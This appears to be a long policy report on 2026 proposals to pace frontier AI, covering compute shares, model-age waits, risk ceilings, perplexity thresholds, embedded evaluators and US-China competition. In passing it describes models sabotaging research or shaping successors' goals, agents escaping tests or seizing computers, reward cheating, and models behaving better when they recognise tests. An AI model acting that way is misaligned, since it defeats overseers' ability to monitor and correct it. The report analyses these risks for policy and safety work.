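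Total research transparency, as in Plan A, would make this simpler. But the group thinks it would be less desirable if only the United States required it, because Chinese companies could use the published results without publishing their own. The group also considers a private safety share a competitive alternative. Under that alternative, auditors would confirm that the work was about safety and estimate how much it also improved the company's models.

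### Keeping new models out of AI research

The model-age rule would let companies train and sell new models, but they could not use a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. For example, they could not use a model completed in January to develop its successors until October. This would slow recursive self-improvement by delaying each generation's contribution to later ones.

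Customers could also get to know a model before its developer used it for research, which is the reverse of the usual order today. The delay would also mean that a model able to sabotage research, or to train its successor to serve the older model's goals, would get the chance to do so later.

People who doubt that AI can speed up its own development might accept the rule, because if they are right, it would be only a small burden on companies. However, the rule would not limit how much compute companies used, so they could still make progress by training larger models.

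Auditors would have to read what models were doing and decide what counted as AI research. Designing a training run clearly would count and fixing billing software clearly wouldn't, but speeding up a tool used for both is harder to classify. Exemptions for safety research and monitoring would be useful, but a company could use them to disguise other work. The group suggests combining the rule with a published share of compute for safety, and banning safety research on the rest of the company's compute.

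### A ceiling on risk

If governments could run it well, the group would most favour a rule that limits risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to a catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require every company to keep its average below a ceiling.

This could reward precautions that a simple slowdown would not. If a company caught a model trying to shape its successor's goals, withdrawing the model would reduce the danger more than training the next one slowly. A company could also get a lower estimate by using a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or by spending more on monitoring.

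To illustrate a possible ceiling, the group imagines a US AI industry with three frontier companies. At full speed, AI would go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all intellectual work in a year and a half, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75%. Regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group translates this into a risk of roughly 1% a month for each company.

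If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover after 17 months is

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) = 1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 40%.

The arithmetic is therefore right, but the total depends heavily on how the companies' risks are related. A 1% monthly risk at one company adds up to about 16% over 17 months. If all three companies would fail in the same circumstances, for example because they shared a flawed training method, the industry's total would also be about 16%.

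The total risk also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts, which the rule is meant to extend. Three companies each running a 1% risk a month would reach a total of about 60% over 30 months. To stay at 40%, each would have to keep its monthly risk below about 0.57%. A regulator would therefore have to set a limit on risk for the whole period and divide it among the months. The group expects the monthly ceiling to vary, since the early stages may be less dangerous than the later ones.

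The group admits that a 1% monthly risk of an accident that could permanently disempower humanity is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times higher per hour.

### Whether anyone can estimate these risks

Nobody has shown that they can tell a monthly takeover risk of 1% from one of 3%. Aviation regulators can learn from millions of flights, but after a takeover there might be no chance to learn from the failure. If each company's true risk were 1% a month, three companies would have a 60% chance of getting through 17 months safely. At 3%, they would still have a 21% chance. Seventeen safe months would therefore favour the lower estimate by less than three to one, which would hardly persuade someone who began with a strong view.

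Existing estimates disagree by far more than that, as Soares's figures show. Kokotajlo calls his own probabilities guesses, and METR's published assessment of frontier companies gives no numerical estimate of risk. There is also no agreed point at which an AI takeover becomes irreversible. The group suggests early signs, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's data centres, but considers them somewhat vague.

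Assessors could build a better record by also forecasting smaller events, such as agents escaping a test or getting forbidden access to the internet. The group wants thresholds for several levels of harm, and the less severe ones would give assessors results to learn from. But good forecasts of minor incidents would not prove that they could forecast a takeover. Access to a company does not guarantee good judgement either. OpenAI's staff had the evidence of 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

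A hostile government could abuse a risk ceiling more easily than a compute rule. It could choose assessors who disliked a particular company, and the company would struggle to prove that their estimates were biased. A compute share is the same for every company, and an auditor who ignored a violation would be easier to expose. Numerical risk estimates may be useful as warnings long before they are reliable enough for deciding which companies are allowed to operate.

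### How much the rules might slow progress

The AI Futures Project tested compute shares and the nine-month rule in its forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The simulation of compute shares starts when AI has fully automated software engineering. It assumes that capability research gets the 5% of compute and that safety discoveries add the equivalent of another 5%. Its other settings are the median estimates of two members of the group.

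Compute shares gained most of their extra time while AI was still relatively weak. The nine-month rule allowed faster progress at first and slower progress later. The group would rather gain time later, when haste is more dangerous and stronger AI could help with safety research. By that standard, the nine-month rule has better timing, though the group thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be better than both.

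Plan A assumes that a 200-fold cut in compute slows research at least tenfold, though this is untested. As a rough estimate, if smaller cuts follow the same curve, the fivefold cut from compute shares would slow research at least twofold.

The forecasting model is hard to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), written by one of its researchers, counts 33 adjustable settings in the model and finds the results extremely sensitive to assumptions about how quickly AI learns to handle longer tasks. In December 2025, the forecasting group's own improvements to its model pushed back its forecast for full coding automation by about three to five years. The dates are therefore weak evidence, but the pattern is more believable because it follows from how the rules work. A ban on using new models as research assistants has little effect until those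 models do much of the research.

### Capping and taxing research compute

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the writer Felipe Calero also wants to limit research compute, but by amount instead of percentage. Each company would face a yearly cap on all the compute it used for research and development. Below the cap, it would pay a tax that rose with use, though small companies would pay nothing. A separate cap would limit any single training run.

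Suppose a unit of research compute costs $1 million. A company might pay no tax on its first 100 units, 50% on the next 100 and 200% on the next 100, and be banned from using more than 300. If it used 250 units, it would pay $250 million for the compute and $150 million in tax, and the next unit would cost it $3 million including tax.

Calero uses a cap for dangers that may appear suddenly, such as loss of control, because it limits the amount of research no matter how much companies are willing to pay. For harms that increase gradually, such as changes that society needs time to adapt to, Calero uses a tax, which lets the most valuable research continue but slows companies less as they grow richer. Calero is less keen on tradable permits, which Plan A uses, because an operation used for frontier research may be far more dangerous than one used at a start-up.

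A cap on all research covers the experiments that a limit on single training runs misses, but it also gives companies more to hide. A company could record research as customer service or split into several firms, each with its own cap. Calero would count the compute of related firms together and include any work whose results help the company's research. Inspectors could check the research total by subtracting inference from all the compute a company owns, but this fails if the company has mislabelled research as inference. The limit on single training runs is a second defence, because a huge run is harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments.

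Calero would let a company exceed its usual cap if regulators approved its safety case, which would give the company a commercial reason to invest in safety. But regulators would then have to judge safety, a difficult task that a compute limit otherwise avoids. Company caps also hold back only the leaders, so followers would catch up. The leader could not respond by using more research compute, but it could skip safety tests, as in the 2013 race model.

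### The case against token taxes, building bans and short pauses

A token tax would charge for every piece of text an AI model processes. Calero thinks this targets the wrong thing, because the risk of losing control comes from how capable the best models are, not from how many people use ordinary ones. The tax would reduce AI companies' revenue, which might indirectly slow research, but it would also make AI more expensive for doctors and small businesses. To slow job losses, Calero would tax only the use of more capable models, and only if they were replacing workers instead of helping them. If the tax were too high, customers could switch to running models with public weights themselves.

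Calero objects that a moratorium on new data centres would restrict customers as much as research, and would also hit specialised systems such as AlphaFold that bring scientific benefits with little risk. Companies could also undermine the ban by moving their existing chips from customers to research. But unlike Calero's own plan, a moratorium would be easy to inspect, because large building sites are visible, and it would leave fewer unused chips when a limit ended. It would work better alongside limits on research compute than in place of them.

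Calero objects that a six-month pause now would delay the most useful period for safety research without lengthening it. That period comes just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can study systems close to the ones they fear. Suppose that the compute behind the best models, adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold a year, and that the period begins at 100 times today's level and ends at 1,000 times. It would last from the end of the second year to the end of the third. A six-month pause now would move both dates back six months. A limit that made tenfold growth take two years would double the period's length.

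The overhang from a pause might even shorten the useful period, though Calero thinks this effect may be smaller if AI companies are short of chips anyway.

This argument, like Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause, does not apply to training auditors or writing laws. Calero accepts that a full pause could be right if danger might arrive suddenly, without good warning signs.

### When to start

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should begin once AI has automated so much software engineering that companies would rather lose all their human programmers than their AI. Members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. Some members clearly favour starting strict limits now, while others expect little or no benefit from doing so. Waiting is risky because AI may have passed a more dangerous milestone by the time everyone agrees it has reached this one. The group estimates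 that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted, so strict limits that only Americans follow could not last long.

Calero sees a political case for starting with weak limits and tightening them later, but worries that a government with the power to slow AI might use it when a better tool was available. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, would base the timing on safety rather than fixed dates. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she describes pacing as giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to.

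All members of the AI Futures Project support trying moderate limits immediately. They would begin with a safety share of 5 to 20%, because companies and auditors need practice deciding what to publish. The research could also be useful even if the government never imposed a stricter rule.

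## September–December 2026: company leaders propose limits on capability

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Dario Amodei, who had signed the employees' statement in July, went further and asked for an actual slowdown. By the end of November, he and OpenAI's leaders had proposed limits that would bind their own companies, and both companies had postponed some of their work. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders disagree about how to measure a model's capability and whether governments or developers should set the limits.

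### Amodei's three steps

Amodei cited the break-in at Hugging Face, along with recursive self-improvement, as a reason to slow down. He fears that in 6 to 12 months, agents no better aligned than OpenAI's could seize computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other companies, including Anthropic, have had milder incidents, so he wants every frontier developer to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

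Under his plan, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who would check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

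Amodei considers the evaluators the key to verifying any agreement. He cites the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. But in June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, it had offered to slow down only if all of them did the same.

Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-level access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but did not commit to any policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out. Google kept releasing models, including four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September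 that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

### Five principles for a federal law

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei wants a law because "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

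Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he had already argued in June for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control, or automate AI research. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish-language comparison of the two companies' plans, reports that under the November outline, government agencies or licensed testers would test models and could stop a company from training or releasing one.

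The speed limit would require a company that had trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. The AI Futures Project's model-age rule, proposed in August, works the same way but with a nine-month wait.

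How much a wait slows a company down depends on how often it finishes such a model. If it finishes one every 120 days, a 60-day wait would leave 60 days in which the newest model could help with research, and a 90-day wait would leave 30. If AI speeds up research, a new model might arrive every 48 days, the gap between Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. With a 60-day wait, researchers would then never use the newest model, because another would always replace it first. A fixed wait therefore becomes stricter as progress accelerates, which is when Amodei most wants to slow development.

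In practice the effect would be weaker, because few new models would count as "much more capable". A company could also improve its models in many steps, each too small to trigger the wait. To prevent this, a law could compare each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period, so that small gains would add up.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. A company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for harm caused by its negligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds much of the essay too weak, strongly agrees with both points.

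The fifth principle would require companies to show better safeguards before their models crossed certain thresholds. Anthropic would rather define such thresholds by what models can do than by compute, and its own figures help explain why. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A compute cap at 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the American state laws, would have allowed nearly all of them. A lower cap could have stopped them, but it would have needed constant adjustment as training methods improved.

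### OpenAI's limit relative to people

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, though the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each of a series of capability thresholds.

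The limit relative to people would apply even if researchers solved alignment. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding even if it pursued exactly the goals they gave it. In Plan A, by contrast, governments hold AI at about the level of top human experts only until alignment is solved. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman predicts that the difficulty of monitoring and aligning models will hold back progress first. He thinks society will soon afterwards have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

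He calls this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, but most of them are missing. Diario TI notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Amodei's principles leave these questions to the law, whereas OpenAI relies on standards that developers agree on among themselves.

OpenAI is more specific about measurement and wants to define thresholds by perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ, along with other tests. Perplexity can show that one model is ahead of another, but not how far either is ahead of people, because no perplexity score corresponds to human intelligence.

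### How to calculate perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. To see how well it has learned, a developer gives it text that was not in its training data and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of *n* tokens,

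log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number.

For example, suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of ½, ½, ¼ and 1 in four successive predictions. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.69, 1.39 and 0. Their average is 0.69, so the perplexity is *e*^0.69, which is 2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

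OpenAI's figures, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, are log-perplexities, also known as pretraining loss. They can be below 1 because the minimum log-perplexity is 0. Perplexity itself cannot fall below 1, since no probability can exceed 1. OpenAI does not state the base of its logarithms, but if it used natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities were about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.5 for GPT-4.

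Pachocki reports that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where perplexity is almost exactly 2, but does not know what they will be. Nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at earlier values either.

Pachocki therefore proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Meeting that condition might require a successor to today's main method of doing so, reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

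Most benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right. Pachocki says that those used for GPT-2 were largely exhausted by the time of GPT-4, but that perplexity still distinguishes today's models. Perplexity can also be used whether people or AI systems did the research behind a model. And a raw model probably has less opportunity to hide its ability when predicting ordinary text than when carrying out tasks that it may recognise as a test.

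### The acceleration since February 2026

METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the models released since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). At the earlier rate, going from 0.76 to Pachocki's window of 0.70 to 0.68 would take roughly three years. At the later rate it would take five or six months, which is little time to invent a new way of monitoring models.

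However, the earlier rate is an average of very uneven progress. Log-perplexity fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the first line falls in three and a half years. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, scored little better. During those years OpenAI improved its models mainly through later stages of training. METR's factor of seven therefore compares less than ten months of rapid progress in pre-training with a period that was mostly a plateau.

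Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, worries that the sudden change may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, partly because OpenAI had little text that was not in its training data.

Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing power. He attributes a smaller part to automation, but AI did contribute meaningfully to the design of the newest models. He thinks AI could bring a rapid series of pre-training discoveries as early as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up. If so, a limit on perplexity would start to constrain developers just when they most wanted to exceed it.

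### Models with the same loss but different abilities

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, reflects only pre-training. Reinforcement learning can then make the model far more capable without improving those predictions. This was the main objection that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised on 4 December. IT之家 reports OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

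| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. Similarly, three Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

A limit on pre-training would also push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat for rewards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Kaplan's reply that companies could use the time to find better training methods. Those methods would create an overhang.

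Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pre-training, and he wants to combine it with other measurements. He sees pre-training as the source of a model's hidden abilities, which later stages bring out. If so, a limit on loss would also restrict what reinforcement learning could bring out. But the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much a company could still gain while staying within the limit. It is also unproven that lower perplexity causes new abilities. Mowshowitz notes that nearly everything about AI models has improved over the same years, so the breakthroughs in mathematics may have had other causes.

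The scale could mislead regulators. Some text is impossible to predict, so the lowest achievable loss is above 0, but nobody knows what it is. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If the floor were 0.60, for example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a further fall of only 0.05 would remove half of what remained. Limits set at equal intervals would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

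### Comparing scores between companies

Developers split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one developer splits the text into 250 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.80. If the other splits it into 200 longer tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 1.00, which looks much worse. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens, which would give both models the same score.

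Microsoft has already shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data, using the same tokens, and got 0.819. Suleyman says this is close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But the data comes from OpenAI's private codebase, so most outsiders cannot repeat the test. Another company's model might also do badly on it simply because it had learned from different code.

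A company that wanted to stay within the limit could make its score look worse by leaving out training data that resembled the test, then teaching those skills later with reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that the measure would become easier to game once companies had a reason to do so. To prevent this, evaluators would need to choose the test text themselves, keep it secret, and see what each company had trained on.

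OpenAI accepted that its figures would give competitors a clearer view of its position, and it can see from Microsoft's score how far behind Microsoft is. In the 2013 race model, such knowledge can make close competitors less careful. This knowledge is more useful if developers have already agreed where to stop, because each can then see whether the others are near the limit.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself. He would combine capability scores with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a delay before new models help build their successors. OpenAI also wants to require developers to report some of this publicly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*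 estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March.

Models can often recognise capability and alignment tests, which makes the results less reliable. In Anthropic's automated tests, as reported by IT之家, larger models have lower (better) misalignment scores, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that larger models are also more aware of being tested, so they may only appear better behaved. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. A regulator would therefore do better to require several kinds of evidence than to rely on either company's preferred measure.

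### What the companies postponed

Both companies held back some work before any law required it.

| Decision | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September | Only OpenAI's own statement |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model never came out, and news reports gave reasons |
| Anthropic moved pre-training of its next model from November to January | Its share prospectus mentions a delay, but the dates are its own |
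| Anthropic put general releases of new frontier models on hold | Whether new models appear |
| Anthropic barred each new frontier model from capability research for 14 days | Nothing, unless evaluators report on it |

OpenAI says that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. A company in an assurance game faces the same uncertainty about what the others will do.

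OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company's own tests can stop a commercial product. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The decision kept the model from customers, but OpenAI had already trained it. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

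Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. No particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. If so, a six-week delay now means forgoing about as much progress as a three-month delay did then.

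Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. It adds that the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October before it went public, already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The newsletter accepts that there was probably some delay, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But Mowshowitz notes that the same prospectus warned that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors could hardly treat the essay as a binding plan.

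The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic exempts work on alignment and security and decides for itself what belongs in those categories. If a new model arrived every 120 days, the rule would keep each one out of capability research for about an eighth of that time. The rule is useful mainly as a trial, because Anthropic can find out how hard it is to separate safety research from other research before anyone has to enforce a wait of 60 or 90 days.

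### How independent evaluators can be

METR's recent investigation at Anthropic comes closest to a trial of the access that Amodei wants. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's best estimate was that progress had roughly doubled in speed, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

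Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on anything removed. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report, Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal.

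This may be an acceptable compromise for slowing a race, because a rival mainly needs a credible answer to a narrow question, such as whether Anthropic has started its next training run. METR could answer that without publishing any methods. The arrangement works less well for questions that require judgement, because much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations and outside researchers cannot check whether METR chose the right one.

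Both companies now admit evaluators, but Mowshowitz says neither has given them the same access as an employee, because both have intellectual property to protect. Anthropic had earlier proposed that evaluators should have no financial ties to a company. That would remove one source of pressure, but evaluators that need a company's permission to enter the building and publish their findings still have a reason not to offend it. A law could give evaluators the right to enter and to publish.

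Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused them of breaking its policies on sensitive information, an accusation they dispute. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

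The public cannot tell which account is right. Either way, the three researchers fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, evaluators will learn less, no matter how many documents they can read. Legal protection for employees who answer evaluators' questions would help, provided the law specified which secrets they could share.

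### Antitrust law and the White House accord

Companies that want to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, which treats an agreement between competitors to restrict output much more harshly than a decision each makes alone. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

Kaplan says companies could adopt Pachocki's limits individually. If each publicly announced the same limit without making a deal, the legal risk would probably be smaller. But each could also drop its limit at any time, as Anthropic did in February when it withdrew its promise to pause training under certain conditions. Rivals would therefore have less reason to hold back. A law that set the limit would avoid this trade-off, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than each other.

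Altman says companies agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to establish standards and best practices for safety, and he hopes they will discuss perplexity as part of that work. Amodei says the accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. A government-backed forum makes it easier for competitors to talk, but agreeing to stop at a threshold is much harder than agreeing on good practice.

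### Anthropic's draft bill and the new Congress

In mid-October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, would let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court, and would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

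Amodei's November essay is stricter on all three points. Testers outside the government would need a licence, those testers or an agency could block a model, and states could go beyond the federal rules in most areas. Legislators will have to see whether Anthropic's next draft matches the essay, because the company's lobbying will affect the law more directly than an outline of principles will.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Congress would have to decide how to define a much more capable model, who issues the licences, and how quickly a court must hear a company's appeal.

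### The charge of regulatory capture

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that the leading companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers, who cannot afford large legal teams. Freedom Bunker's report of his remarks shows how suspicious some readers were of Anthropic's motives. Earlier in the year, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported similar doubts about Anthropic's June call for a way to pause, which came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* suggested that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but judged that Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere.

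Sincere people can propose rules that favour their own company, so the effects of each rule matter more than the motives behind it. The waiting period mostly burdens the leading companies if it applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does. Much of the cost of tests, audits and evaluators is the same for a small company as for a large one, which makes it a heavier burden for the small company. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by exempting small developers from most duties, as the state laws do.

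Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. The leaked bill would have addressed this concern by requiring officials to convince a court first. But safety advocates disliked the bill partly because a government that must prove an imminent catastrophe may act too late. One compromise would be to let an agency block a model for a few weeks and require the agency to justify any longer ban in court.

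### The view that the plans are too weak

Mowshowitz has the opposite worry, that a law requiring tests would change little unless someone can act on a bad result, because the leading companies already test their models and let outsiders test them. He doubts anyone can specify a risk report that xAI or Meta could not game if they wanted to. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy, which suggests to him that companies will submit one document for the law and use a different one in practice.

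Amodei's principles partly address this objection, because testers could block a model and embedded evaluators would see the evidence behind a risk report. To address it fully, the law would also have to state which results require a block. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's proposal because that proposal includes no regulator.

Mowshowitz also challenges Amodei's claim that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable. Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain why he is confident about safety or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. He asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. Such a pause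 would remove the fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but not the other two reasons, so the answer would show whether Amodei objects to any pause or only to a unilateral one.

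## September–December 2026: China and whether one country can slow down

Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Opponents of any slowdown use the same argument against much milder limits. An American law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. If Chinese developers are only a few months behind and keep working at full speed, they could soon have the most capable AI in the world. They could use it for hacking, weapons and building even better AI, which might make their lead permanent. The slowdown would not prevent accidents either, because less careful developers would then be at the frontier.

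KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September President Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Trump opposes the slowdown that Amodei wants, but both consider a Chinese lead dangerous.

The argument works only if the American lead is short, a slowdown would use it up quickly, being first brings a very large advantage, and China is unwilling to slow down too. The quality of the evidence for these four claims varies widely.

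### How far ahead American companies are

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capability at 4 to 8 months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Trump puts the lead at a year to 18 months, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Anthropic gives the highest numbers. In a policy paper quoted by the news site HODL FM, it claims that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they acted now.

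| Who | Lead | What kind of estimate it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months | Forecasters' judgement of raw capability |
| Amodei | Rarely above 6 to 12 months | Judgement of a company leader who competes with Chinese developers |
| Trump | 12 to 18 months | A politician's remark |
| Anthropic's policy paper | 12 to 24 months | A goal for 2028 that depends on stricter controls |

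None of these figures is a measurement. Amodei's range overlaps with the AI Futures Project's, and Anthropic's higher figure describes a future the company wants the government to bring about. KPBS notes that Chinese models are already just as capable by some measures, and often cheaper.

The lead in computing power is much larger. An analysis cited in the Anthropic paper projects that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will supply only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Chinese companies stay closer in models than in chips partly because they use smuggled chips, rent American ones in foreign data centres and learn from American models. Even if China can match last spring's best model, it may lack the computing power to build next year's. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second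 Pacing the Frontier Essay* may therefore be right to estimate a larger lead than Amodei does, especially if China had to advance the frontier by itself.

### Why slower American progress would also slow China

Chinese AI developers progress faster partly because they can draw on American work. They can train their models on the outputs of American ones, use methods that American researchers discovered, and perhaps steal code or weights. If frontier development slowed in the United States, they would have less to copy.

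Distillation is the best-documented route. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil models such as Claude and GPT. According to KPBS, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. The ministry objected more to the charge of wrongdoing than to the claim that Chinese developers use distillation. Neither side has shown how much distillation adds to Chinese progress.

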